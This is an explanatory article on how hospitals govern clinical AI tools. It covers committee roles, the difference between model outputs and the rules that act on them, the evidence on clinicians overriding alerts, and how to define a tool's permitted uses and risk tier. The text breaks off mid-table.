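# How clinicians review AI outputs, set safe uses and flag harmful rules in hospital AI governance

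## Hospital AI tools, the rules around them and the committees that govern them

Hospital AI governance means deciding which AI tools staff may use, for which patients, for what purpose and under whose supervision, and monitoring those tools once they are in use. Hospitals that do this formally assign it to an AI governance committee, which approves, limits, monitors and withdraws tools. Clinicians sit on the committee, answer for particular tools, and care for the patients the tools concern. Much of hospitals' confidence in AI depends on the belief that a doctor or nurse will notice when something has gone wrong.

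The committees are newer than many of the tools. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide deck from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US membership body of health systems, technology companies and patient groups, reports that 72% of health systems are using or piloting AI but under 30% have a formal governance framework. It gives no source for either figure. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of governance frameworks, notes that most US hospitals use predictive models but only half assess them for bias and two-thirds for accuracy.

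### Four kinds of tool

The oldest kind is the hand-written alert, a message that appears in the electronic health record whenever a condition set by a person is met. For example, a warning opens when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. These alerts are not strictly AI, because nothing in them is learned from data. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, September 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, the largest US healthcare accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), defines health AI tools by their predictive or generative methods. But hospitals often deliver a model's predictions through the same kind of alert, so a nurse may have no way to tell whether a hand-written rule or a model triggered it.

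Predictive scores come from models trained on past patients' records. The model uses a current patient's data to compute a probability or a risk level. The usual example is a score for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The score updates as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive, and is meant to rise before staff would otherwise become worried.

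Image-reading software marks or classifies findings on scans, such as a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on a chest X-ray. Hussein and colleagues use this example to show how such software goes wrong. In one common public set of images, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a chest tube in place to treat it. A model trained on those images may learn to detect the tube instead. It would then look accurate on similar images but be least useful for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

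Generative AI drafts notes, summaries of long records and replies to patients' messages. One widely used type records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note from it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy and its partners at Duke Health, lists the particular dangers of using large language models in this role: they invent content, their outputs vary from one run to the next, and their wording is authoritative however uncertain the content is. When a note is fluent throughout, a reader can't pick out a false sentence by how it is written.

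### The output and the rule

An output is what a tool produces for one case, such as a risk score, an image finding or a draft note. A rule is a fixed instruction that turns a condition or an output into an alert, an order or a required action. For example, "This patient's sepsis risk is 20%" is an output, while "If the score is above the threshold, start the sepsis protocol" is a rule that starts the hospital's standard sequence of care steps. Rules can also move a flagged X-ray to the top of the radiologist's list or require a doctor's signature before a drafted note enters the record.

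Either an AI tool's output or the hospital's rule for acting on it can be wrong while the other is right. In an example with invented numbers, a score gives two patients a 20% chance of sepsis, which is accurate because one in five patients like them has it. The hospital's rule starts the sepsis protocol at 15%, so both patients are due a large, fast infusion of fluid. This is a reasonable precaution for one patient, but the other has severe heart failure, and the fluid may end up in her lungs. The error is in the rule, which doesn't account for her heart failure.

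A hospital can also have a sensible threshold and protocol but a risk score that comes out too low. Joyce and colleagues point to earlier analyses of sepsis and risk models, in which models trained on historically skewed data could underestimate non-white patients' risk, so these patients got fewer alerts and later attention.

In another, less clear case, an output is accurate about one thing but people use it to measure something else. Hussein and colleagues describe an algorithm that used healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare need, which led to the false conclusion that Black patients were healthier than white patients. Such an output might forecast spending well, but the error arises when someone reads it as a measure of illness.

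A test of accuracy compares outputs with what turned out to be true, and the heart-failure patient's score would pass easily. A hospital that audits only outputs can therefore go on harming patients like her for a long time without noticing a problem in its figures. The remedies for a faulty model and a harmful rule also differ. The vendor usually controls the model, and retraining it may take months, whereas the hospital normally controls its own thresholds and protocols and could in principle change them within days.

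### From request to withdrawal

The committee's work on a tool begins with a request, either because a department wants something new or because a vendor has added AI to software the hospital already owns. At Bryan Health, a health system in Nebraska, a governance workgroup first decides whether a proposal needs full review. If it does, five groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) each assess it with their own twelve questions. The workgroup then combines the answers into one risk profile for the people who will install the tool. Joyce and colleagues, who describe this process, report that Bryan Health is still defining how it will oversee tools after launch.

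The deployment team does most of the preparation. Joyce and colleagues want at least two kinds of knowledge on it: someone who understands the clinical work that the tool will affect, and someone who understands the software, even when the software comes from a vendor. The team

- states what the tool is for and in what clinical setting;
- lists its known risks by severity and likelihood, with a remedy for each;
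- supplies test results, ideally from the hospital's own patients;
- proposes what to monitor afterwards, and which values should trigger action;
- names the people who will answer for each of these things;
- plans how to switch the tool off, including how staff will work without it.

A separate governance team reviews all this, may ask for changes, and reports to the committee. The tool also goes into a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the hospital, which lists each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person.

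In CHAI's six-step version of the process, a hospital adds silent testing and a small pilot before full launch. In silent testing, the tool runs on live patient data, but the staff treating those patients don't see its outputs. After launch, an audit informs the decision to keep, refine or retire the tool. Joyce and colleagues add that this decision can be reopened sooner if a monitored value crosses its limit, someone reports a safety event or the vendor changes the software. They also note that when people leave their jobs, the hospital has to reassign their responsibilities for a tool.

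### Who sits on the committee, and what the clinicians do

The frameworks in Hussein and colleagues' review generally recommend a mixed committee of data scientists, developers, clinical experts, ethicists, lawyers and patient representatives. The clinical experts are there to judge whether outputs are accurate and what their field needs. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest a similar group, adding executives, cybersecurity staff and people who handle incident reports. But they say only that the team "could include" these kinds of expertise "as appropriate", and they list clinical and operational expertise in the same entry. They want someone with technology expertise to lead implementation, so a hospital could follow that passage fully with very few practising clinicians on the team.

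The term "clinician" is also too broad. In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped develop CHAI's later governance playbooks, describes the effort to have nurses named explicitly among the groups a governance body should represent. He reasons that a nurse may see an effect on workflow or patient care that others miss, while a physician may see an effect on clinical decisions. That seems right, particularly for alerts, since the person who has to respond to them is often a nurse.

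The committee does not have to be a new body. Duke-Margolis (2024) found through interviews that governance structures vary widely and still work, and advised health systems to choose one that fits their resources. Clinicians hold four roles in any of these structures and see different things in each.

A *committee member* judges many tools, mostly from documents and before the tools are in use. She can refuse a tool or limit its use, but she may never see it running on a ward.

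The *clinical owner* is the named clinician accountable for how one tool is used in care. At Duke Health, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are responsible for putting the remedy in place after a safety event. The clinical owner knows the tool and the ward well and has often championed the purchase.

A *reviewer of safety events* helps investigate incidents and near misses. At Duke Health, a clinical reviewer from the AI governance team joins the ordinary patient-safety investigation whenever a report is flagged as involving AI.

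The *treating clinician* is the nurse, doctor, pharmacist or other professional caring for the patient whom the output concerns. Only this one of the four has the patient in front of them, and they can override an output or a rule, which means deciding not to follow it. But they don't see patterns across wards. If a score misses the same kind of patient every week on six wards, each treating clinician sees one odd case, and someone else has to put the cases together.

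In a small hospital one doctor may hold two or three of these roles, but Joyce and colleagues advise that the governance team overseeing a deployment should, "if possible", share no members with the team that carries it out. They don't give a reason, but the tasks they assign suggest one. The deployment team writes the risk plan, supplies the test results and proposes the thresholds at which the hospital should worry. If the same people then approve all that, nobody else has checked it. They have also usually spent months on the tool and want it to go live, which can lead them to set a lenient threshold in good faith.

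Joyce and colleagues accept that some hospitals will put governance staff on the deployment team. They also allow either team to monitor the tool and investigate safety events after launch, provided that the responsibility is clear. A hospital could therefore separate the teams for approval and then leave the people who launched the tool to investigate its failures. The clinical owner's knowledge is essential in such an investigation, but it seems unwise to rely on the owner alone for clinical judgment.

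### The national guidance and the certification

No general US rule requires hospitals to organise themselves this way. The closest thing to a common standard is the September 2025 guidance, which *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes as non-binding. The guidance is still influential because the Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 US healthcare organisations and programmes (CHAI, 2025).

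The guidance has seven elements. Hospitals should have AI policies and a governance structure that keeps the board informed; protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where appropriate; secure their data; monitor the tools' quality; report safety events confidentially to an independent body; assess risks and bias; and train staff, including in the limits of the tools they use.

The Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to monitor an AI tool according to how close it is to decisions about care and what could happen if it performed badly. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks, while tools that help with administration or documentation can have periodic ones. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but AI-drafted notes are hard to classify because they are documentation that later becomes evidence for someone else's decisions. Joyce and colleagues are more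 cautious, and advise hospitals to treat language models in clinical and "clinical-adjacent" work as a source of meaningful risk.

Under the guidance, hospitals should handle AI-related harm and near misses (errors that could have harmed a patient but were caught or had no effect) like any other patient safety event. Its examples are unsafe recommendations, a drop in performance after an update, and biased outputs, all of which most naturally describe faults in the tool. "Unsafe recommendations" might also cover a dangerous rule for using a sound score, but a nurse reading the list might not think to report one.

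CHAI (2026) released more detailed instructions on 27 May 2026, in governance playbooks covering eight areas, from AI policy to staff training. They explain how to structure committees, take in requests, escalate concerns, handle clinicians' overrides and retire tools. They also serve as a framework for the voluntary certification that the Joint Commission launched days later, in June.

The Joint Commission's AI governance certification assesses an organisation under five headings: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and validation of safety, performance and responsible use; and transparency, education and training. The law firm Hooper Lundy stresses in *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) that the certification does not cover individual AI products or appropriate use cases. Certification therefore means that a hospital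 has a process for judging a tool such as its sepsis alert, but not that the tool works well.

The Joint Commission's announcement, reproduced at length in MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026), does not mention a requirement that clinicians at certified hospitals review AI outputs. The detailed standards may still include one, since the announcement is only a summary. The September 2025 guidance refers to keeping humans in the decision-making process but sets no general duty to review each output.

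CHAI's tool for sorting AI by risk includes clinician review as one measure. A product rates as low risk if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it, medium if the review is optional, and high if there is none. The scale doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors. Joyce and colleagues warn that such review is "not foolproof" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led to its rejection. A hospital that relies on the low rating alone is assuming that its reviewers catch errors, which is what it most needs to find out.

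Clinicians have three tasks in governing hospital AI tools. Before a tool goes live, they help decide which patients and decisions it can be used for and what supervision it needs. They review its outputs, both in samples and one at a time during care. They also flag harmful rules, which are rules that injure or endanger an identifiable group of patients when staff follow them as written. This last task is the easiest to leave unassigned, because every output involved may be correct.

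## When clinical judgement catches what a rule misses, and when it makes things worse

A few years ago, an ambulance brought an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure to the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping out. While Hart listened to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system issued a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told him to get the woman into a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

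When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys weren't working properly, so her body couldn't clear a large infusion of fluid, which might end up in her lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

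The story is one nurse's account, reported by the journalist Hilke Schellmann in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). A hospital spokesperson declined to comment on a specific case but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". The AI Incident Database's *Report 6873* (2026) reprints the article without adding a second witness, and its title includes the hedges "purportedly" and "potentially inappropriate".

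The article does not give the woman's diagnosis or outcome. She may well have had sepsis, in which case the alert was correct. By Hart's account, the error was that the charge nurse treated the alert as sufficient reason to give fluids, when neither the alert nor the order took account of the woman's kidneys. It is also unclear whether the written protocol was at fault. It may have contained an exception for dialysis patients that the charge nurse overlooked in a hurry, in which case the remedy would be training. If it had no such exception, it was a harmful rule, and the next dialysis patient would again depend on someone like Hart to intervene.

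We also can't know what the fluids would have done. Hart believed they could have caused a life-threatening complication, and the doctor's choice of dopamine suggests the doctor partly agreed. But the charge nurse was a clinician too, and was also using clinical judgement in deciding that the protocol should stand.

### How a sensible rule fails a particular patient

Some failures happen because the relevant fact isn't in the record. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies healthcare algorithms, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out much of what doctors and nurses notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, described patients who looked unwell to him even though their laboratory results and monitor didn't show it. A patient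 who chatted at breakfast may give one-word answers at noon with no change in pulse or temperature.

In the BioButton pilot at UC Davis Health in California, for example, the device missed signs that it had no way to measure. The BioButton is a sensor about the size of a half-dollar that sticks to a patient's chest. Houston Methodist also uses it, and there it sends readings to nurses in a 24-hour control room, according to KFF Health News. BioIntelliSense (2023), which makes the device, and UC Davis Health announced in November 2023 that they would use it for bone marrow transplant and cancer patients. They called the programme "transformational" and promised clinicians "unprecedented health status insights".

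Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health for 17 years and a union representative there, found the BioButton's alerts vague. They showed that vital signs had changed but gave no specifics, and she often followed them up and found nothing. Her more serious objection was about haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain), a particular risk for patients on her floor. Nurses had heard that the device could help detect these strokes early, but it tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, which Beebe said change late in a stroke. It did not record the earlier signs, which may be slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty in rousing the patient.

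UC Davis Health stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe said this was because nurses noticed very sick patients deteriorating much faster than the device did. The hospital said only that it had run the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and that the alerts offered no clear advantage over them. Neither gave figures, so the pilot is weak evidence that nurses in general outperform such devices. Beebe's point about strokes doesn't depend on figures, because even a better algorithm working from the same readings couldn't detect slurred speech. Any nurse who knew the disease could have pointed this out before the first patient wore the sensor.

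In other cases the fact is in the record, but whoever wrote the rule didn't think of it. Someone writing a sepsis protocol has a typical septic patient in mind and may not consider dialysis or severe heart failure. Hart's patient could be an example of this or of a missing fact, since the article doesn't say whether the hospital's record showed that she was on dialysis. Designers can anticipate some exceptions. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a model that monitors more than 150 variables and sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence. That should reduce false alarms about sepsis, but it would not have helped a dialysis patient who had sepsis, because the alert would have been correct and the treatment was the problem.

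A rule can also depend on a proxy, which is recorded information used in place of what actually matters, as when the algorithm described earlier used healthcare costs to measure healthcare need. Allergy warnings have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The software checks each new prescription against the patient's allergy list, which is a proxy for how the patient would react to the drug. Suppose a patient once reacted to a tablet that combines oxycodone with acetaminophen (paracetamol), and someone recorded both ingredients as allergies. Every later order for plain acetaminophen then triggers a warning, even if she has taken it for years without trouble. The doctor can find out whether the warning applies by asking her.

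A rule can give a misleading warning when it relies on an out-of-date reading. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied warnings about drugs that are dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Most of the overrides they judged appropriate were for patients whose kidney function had dipped only temporarily. A fixed threshold treats a recovering patient and a worsening one the same way if their latest results are equal. Timing also causes problems when a doctor switches a patient from one blood thinner to another. For a few minutes both drugs are on the medication list, so the software warns of a dangerous combination that nobody intends to give.

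Finally, a rule may serve an aim that the patient doesn't share. Suppose a man dying of cancer has asked for comfort care only, then develops sepsis. The alert is accurate, but the protocol calls for blood tests, infusions and perhaps a move to intensive care, all of which he has declined. More accurate prediction wouldn't solve this. A hospital can record his wishes as an exception that stops the protocol, but people change their minds and may tell the nurse at the bedside first. A patient's wishes justify an override only if the clinician knows what they are, and a doctor who assumes that a frail old woman would rather not be treated doesn't meet that condition.

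This explains how a clinician can be right when a rule is wrong, but not how often that happens. Stories are a poor guide to frequency. We know about Hart's refusal because a doctor backed it and a journalist wrote about it. A nurse who wrongly withheld fluids from a septic patient would be much less likely to volunteer the story.

### The evidence for trusting the formula

Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas for more than seventy years, and the results cast doubt on relying on clinical intuition. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple statistical methods. In nearly all of them, the statistical methods did as well or better.

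*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes clinical from mechanical prediction by how each combines data about a person. In clinical prediction, someone thinks informally about the data, perhaps discusses them at a case conference, and reaches a view. In mechanical prediction, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the answer. Both methods can use the same data, including interviewers' ratings and test results.

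Under this definition, a nurse's impression can be an input to a formula. A hospital could ask nurses to rate how worried they are about each patient from 0 to 10 and add the rating to a risk score. The nurse would still be indispensable as an observer, but the formula might be better at combining her observation with everything else. This weakens one popular defence of bedside judgement, which Mitchell gave in Scientific American, that people have five senses while computers "only get input".

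*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical prediction was substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The gap remained even when clinicians were experienced. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, although such rich personal contact ought to favour them.

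Consistency is probably part of the reason. A formula always gives the same answer to the same data, whereas a doctor may weigh the same laboratory result differently when tired. People also give vivid details too much weight, and they often never learn how their predictions turned out.

Meehl allowed for an exception, which became known as the "broken leg". A formula with a good record predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You should drop the formula's prediction, even though no study has measured how broken legs affect cinema attendance, because the fact is certain, its effect is obvious and it was too rare for the formula to include.

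People are too quick to see "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding a rule. Almost every patient has something unusual about them, and a clinician who makes an exception for each oddity is back to predicting by intuition, which is inconsistent. A dialysis catheter is close to a real broken leg because anyone can see it and its effect on how the patient handles a litre of fluid is well understood. Beebe described her own instinct as "I don't feel right about this patient", which is a much weaker reason to make an exception.

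How far does this research count against a nurse who rejects a single output? Less than it first appears to, for a few reasons.

Most of these studies compared how well clinicians and formulas predict across a whole set of cases. Under a veto, by contrast, the formula's decision stands unless a clinician overrides it. A nurse who would do worse than the formula on a thousand patients could still improve its results if she overrode it for only ten of them and picked the right ten. She could also make the results worse by picking badly, and we can't tell which will happen from her average accuracy.

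The studies also concern predictions, while Hart was objecting to an order. A formula may estimate who has sepsis better than any nurse without showing whether a particular septic patient can tolerate fluids. The formula's advantage also depends on data. A threshold that a committee chose in a meeting is mechanical in that staff apply it the same way each time, but that alone doesn't make it accurate.

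The interview finding's warning about extra information does carry over. More information can make a person's prediction worse if she gives it the wrong weight. A clinician who has everything in the record plus what she sees may therefore still judge less accurately than the rule, so an override needs better support than the fact that she was in the room.

### What happens when doctors override drug alerts

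Medication alerts offer more direct evidence. The software checks each prescription against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If it finds a problem, it warns the doctor, who can change the order or override the warning. Many researchers have reviewed patients' records to judge whether those overrides were reasonable.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of the warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

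In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts and found that the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, depending heavily on the kind of alert.

| Kind of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, Nanji and colleagues | Range across studies, Poly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
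| Duplicate drug | 98% | 82% to 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% | 57% to 82.8% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 0% to 95% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 27% to 87.5% |

(The range for kidney alerts leaves out the 2.2% from Nanji and colleagues, so the true spread is even wider.)

The first column shows that doctors did well with duplicate and allergy warnings, where they often had information that wasn't in the software, such as that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. They did badly with age and kidney warnings. Weak kidneys usually cause no visible sign at the bedside, and the harm from too high a dose may build up slowly, so the doctor's impression that the patient seemed fine was worth little compared with the software's data.

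But these percentages depend on the alerts as well as on the doctors' judgement. Poly and colleagues include two studies of intensive care patients at the same hospital, in which 27% of kidney-alert overrides were appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017. The doctors' judgement is unlikely to have improved that much. Between the studies, the hospital had replaced a system whose alerts it had tailored itself with a commercial one, which added many unimportant warnings about electrolytes such as potassium. Doctors were right to override these warnings, which raised the percentage of appropriate overrides.

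The 2022 study *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose those drugs because they expected the alerts to be poor, so the figure doesn't describe drug alerts in general. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time. A high share of appropriate overrides therefore doesn't show that doctors used good judgement, because a bad rule can produce the same result when they use none.

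That study was unusual in checking alerts that doctors accepted as well as those they overrode. Most of this research looks only at overrides, so it can show when doctors rejected an alert rightly or wrongly, but not how often they followed one that was wrong for the patient. Automation bias would produce errors of that sort. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the claim that clinicians catch what rules miss.

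Whether an override was appropriate is also a judgement. Reviewers, typically pharmacists or doctors, compared each override with criteria drawn from guidelines, and they agreed with one another very well. But a common reason for overriding was "will monitor", and a reasonable plan to monitor a patient doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Only five of the 23 studies in the review looked for injuries from the drugs. All five recorded more of them after inappropriate overrides, which suggests that the reviewers' judgements were at least related to patient harm.

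In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues (2013) reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. Even among these prescribers, 68.2% of the 496 overrides were appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks that included heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much of a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

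These results may not carry over directly to AI tools, because most of the alerts came from hand-written rules or drug databases. A doctor also has a reason to dismiss a drug warning, since it challenges a decision she has just made. Hart was refusing to carry out someone else's order, so he had no decision of his own to defend, and refusing took more effort than clicking past a message.

### Weighing two kinds of error

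Whether overrides help depends on how many wrong alerts a clinician overrides, how many correct ones she overrides, and how much harm comes from following a wrong alert or overriding a correct one. In an example with invented numbers, a rule produces 1,000 alerts, 50 of them wrong. Clinicians A and B each override 40 of the wrong alerts, but A also overrides 20 of the 950 correct ones, while B overrides 95.

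| | Wrong alerts followed | Correct alerts ignored | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrides | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Clinician A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Clinician B | 10 | 95 | 105 |

A and B are equally good at catching the rule's mistakes, so a hospital that counted only those catches would praise them both. But A reduces total errors from 50 to 30, while B increases them to more than 100.

B might still do more good than harm, because the errors may not be equally serious. Call the harm from following a wrong alert W and the harm from ignoring a correct one R. If nobody overrides, the total harm is 50W. With B in charge it is 10W + 95R. B improves matters when

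10W + 95R < 50W,

which simplifies to 95R < 40W, or W/R > 95/40. So B helps if following a wrong alert does more than about 2.4 times the harm of ignoring a correct one. For A the same calculation gives 20/40, so she helps as long as following a wrong alert does more than half the harm of ignoring a correct one.

B is an asset if wrong alerts trigger a dangerous treatment and correct ones only speed up care that would have happened within the hour anyway. With sepsis, delay can also be deadly, so it is far from obvious that she helps.

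The same arithmetic works for the medication studies if we treat an appropriate override as the rejection of a wrong alert. Of B's 135 overrides, 40 (about 30%) reject a wrong alert. Cho and colleagues found that 29.4% of overrides of kidney warnings for outpatients were appropriate, so the break-even ratio is almost the same, at 2.4. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, 2.2% of overrides of kidney warnings were appropriate, so following a wrong warning would have to be about 44 times as harmful as ignoring a correct one for the overrides to break even. That seems unlikely, because following a wrong warning often means a lower dose or a different drug.

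Allergy warnings show the reverse. When 96.5% of overrides are appropriate, overriding does more good than harm unless ignoring a correct warning is more than about 28 times as bad as following a wrong one. Overriding is fine if the risk is a mild rash. But if the reaction could close the patient's throat and the alternative is a slightly less convenient antibiotic, ignoring a correct warning may be more than 28 times as bad, so even a very good record of overrides doesn't justify casualness about the most dangerous alerts.

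The quality of the rule matters as much as the clinician's skill. Suppose B still overrides 80% of wrong alerts and 10% of correct ones, but the rule improves until it is wrong for only 5 patients in 1,000. She now overrides 4 wrong alerts and about 100 correct ones. Her break-even ratio rises from 2.4 to about 25, which makes the same habits hazardous.

The opposite happens with a poor rule. Mitchell estimates that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives, but policy requires bedside staff to assess every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors these systems and that decisions remain with care teams. If half of 1,000 alerts were wrong, B's habits would lead her to dismiss 400 of the wrong ones and 50 of the correct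 ones. She would help unless ignoring a correct alert did more than eight times as much harm as acting on a false one. Frequent overrides may therefore be a sign that the rule needs repair.

### When an override is likely to help

Clinicians have the strongest case for overriding a rule when they can name a specific fact that the rule leaves out. The fact should be one a colleague could check, such as a catheter, a drug the patient tolerated last month or a recorded refusal of treatment. It should also bear directly on the action the rule requires. A dialysis catheter is a reason to question a large infusion of fluid, but not to doubt that the patient has sepsis or to delay her antibiotics.

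Clinical judgement is weaker when the clinician has the same data as the tool but weighs them differently. Grove and colleagues' results apply most directly here, and they support using the formula, provided someone has tested it on similar patients. Judgement is weakest when the tool measures something the clinician can't perceive, as with the kidney warnings.

The harm from a mistaken override also depends on what the clinician does next. The calculation above assumes that nothing else is done after an alert is ignored, but Hart's patient got dopamine. If the alert was right, going straight to another treatment or a second opinion reduces the harm, so B's record would be much easier to defend if each of her 95 mistaken overrides had brought a doctor to the bedside within minutes.

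Hospitals influence this by how hard they make it to disagree with the AI. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, notes that clinicians in some organisations feel they must explain themselves more when they ignore AI guidance than when they follow it, and argues that they should be able to override it easily and without unnecessary administrative work. That would help Clinician A, but it would also make it easier for Clinician B to ignore correct alerts, so removing every demand for a reason seems a mistake. A few words naming the fact behind the decision ("on dialysis", "took this in March") take little time to write and may prompt a clinician who has no such fact to think again.

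A bare feeling that something is wrong rarely meets these conditions, but it can still be useful if it leads a clinician to add care. If Beebe feels uneasy about a patient no device has flagged and goes back to check on him, a mistake takes up only a few minutes of her time. But a patient could die if a nurse wrongly withholds sepsis treatment because he looks well to her.

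## Deciding what a tool may be used for

When a nurse overrides an alert, she is often correcting a decision that someone made months earlier without her patient in mind. Many of the facts that justify overrides are common enough to predict. Every large hospital treats patients who are on dialysis, have heart failure or have refused intensive care, so its committee can plan for them before a tool goes live. The committee does this in the statement of permitted use, which sets out who may use the tool, for which patients, for what decision and with what review.

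### What the statement has to settle

The statement begins with the decision that the tool informs, which "predicts sepsis" does not specify. The same score could help a nurse choose whom to see next, a doctor decide whether to give antibiotics, or a bed manager decide who needs intensive care. A score that is good enough for the nurse may be too unreliable for the other two. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) lists the controls that different kinds of clinical AI need, which for predictive tools include defining the target and how far ahead the tool predicts. A warning about the next hour calls for a different response than one about the next two days, and a clinician is needed to specify each response.

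Naming a tool's users takes more than a list of job titles, which doesn't show who is on the ward at three in the morning or whether that person may order a blood test. For high-risk tools, Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could require users to hold a formal credential.

Choosing which patients to include probably needs the most clinical knowledge. The vendor can describe the patients whose records trained the model, but clinicians know how the hospital's own patients differ from them. Pregnancy raises the normal pulse, for example, and some heart drugs hold the pulse down during an infection. Clinicians also know that the hospital can make an exception for a group of patients either by switching an alert off or by keeping it and changing the response. Dialysis patients get sepsis too, so switching the alert off would spare them an unsuitable infusion, but staff would miss some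 of their infections.

Required inputs are the data that must be present and recent before anyone relies on an output. The IT department can confirm that blood pressure readings reach the software, but a nurse may know that on a busy ward the eight o'clock readings are not entered until half past nine, so a score that looks current is based on readings that are ninety minutes old. The statement should also specify what the screen shows when an input is missing, so that staff do not mistake a missing score for a low one.

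The next item to decide is what an output may trigger, which matters most for patients' safety. In *AI governance has to follow the work*, Josephson (2026) separates several things that software might do with a referral letter: read it, suggest where it should go, put it in a queue, or update the patient's record. Similarly, a sepsis tool could display a score, alert a nurse, prepare an order for a doctor to sign, or place the order itself. If the committee approves the tool without specifying which of these it may do, whoever configures the software will decide.

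The statement must also specify the review required before anyone acts. Josephson asks whether the reviewer can see the source information, whether any uncertainty is visible, and whether she can correct a suggestion before it takes effect. A signature from someone who can do none of these provides little review. Joyce and colleagues add that safeguards should be practical and not create undue burden, which clinicians are best placed to judge. A four-minute check that a nurse has to do forty times a shift would take more than two and a half hours, and she would soon stop doing it properly.

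The list of known failures comes partly from the vendor's tests and partly from clinicians, who can guess where the tool will perform poorly. Clinicians also need to write the backup procedure for when the tool is off, because after two years with a sepsis alert, a ward may have nurses who have never screened for sepsis without one.

Finally, the statement sets conditions for suspending the tool. Analysts can tell the committee what the hospital can measure, but deciding how many missed cases are tolerable is a clinical and ethical judgement. It is better to make that judgement before launch, because afterwards people may be tempted to excuse poor results.

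### Sorting tools by risk

A committee can't give every tool the same scrutiny. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts its tools into high, medium and low risk, according to *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment go through rigorous rounds of validation, while a scheduling assistant gets a lighter review.

Joyce and colleagues base their assessments on the severity and likelihood of harm. A committee can easily underestimate likelihood if it thinks about single uses. If a note-drafting tool makes a dangerous error in one note in 10,000, a hospital that uses it for 500,000 notes a year should expect about 50 dangerous errors a year.

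Three other properties affect how much harm an error does. The first is how close the output is to a treatment decision, since each step in between gives somebody a chance to notice the mistake. The second is reversibility. A doctor can cancel a mistaken scan order, but can't easily remove a litre of fluid from a patient whose kidneys don't work. The third is autonomy, or how much the software does before a person has to act.

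The ratings below are an illustration.

| Use | Worst plausible harm | Closeness to treatment | Reversibility | Autonomy | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant proposes appointment times | Delayed visit | Distant | Easy | Low | Low |
| AI drafts a note that a doctor signs | Wrong drug history in the record | One or more steps away | Easy if someone notices soon | Low | Medium |
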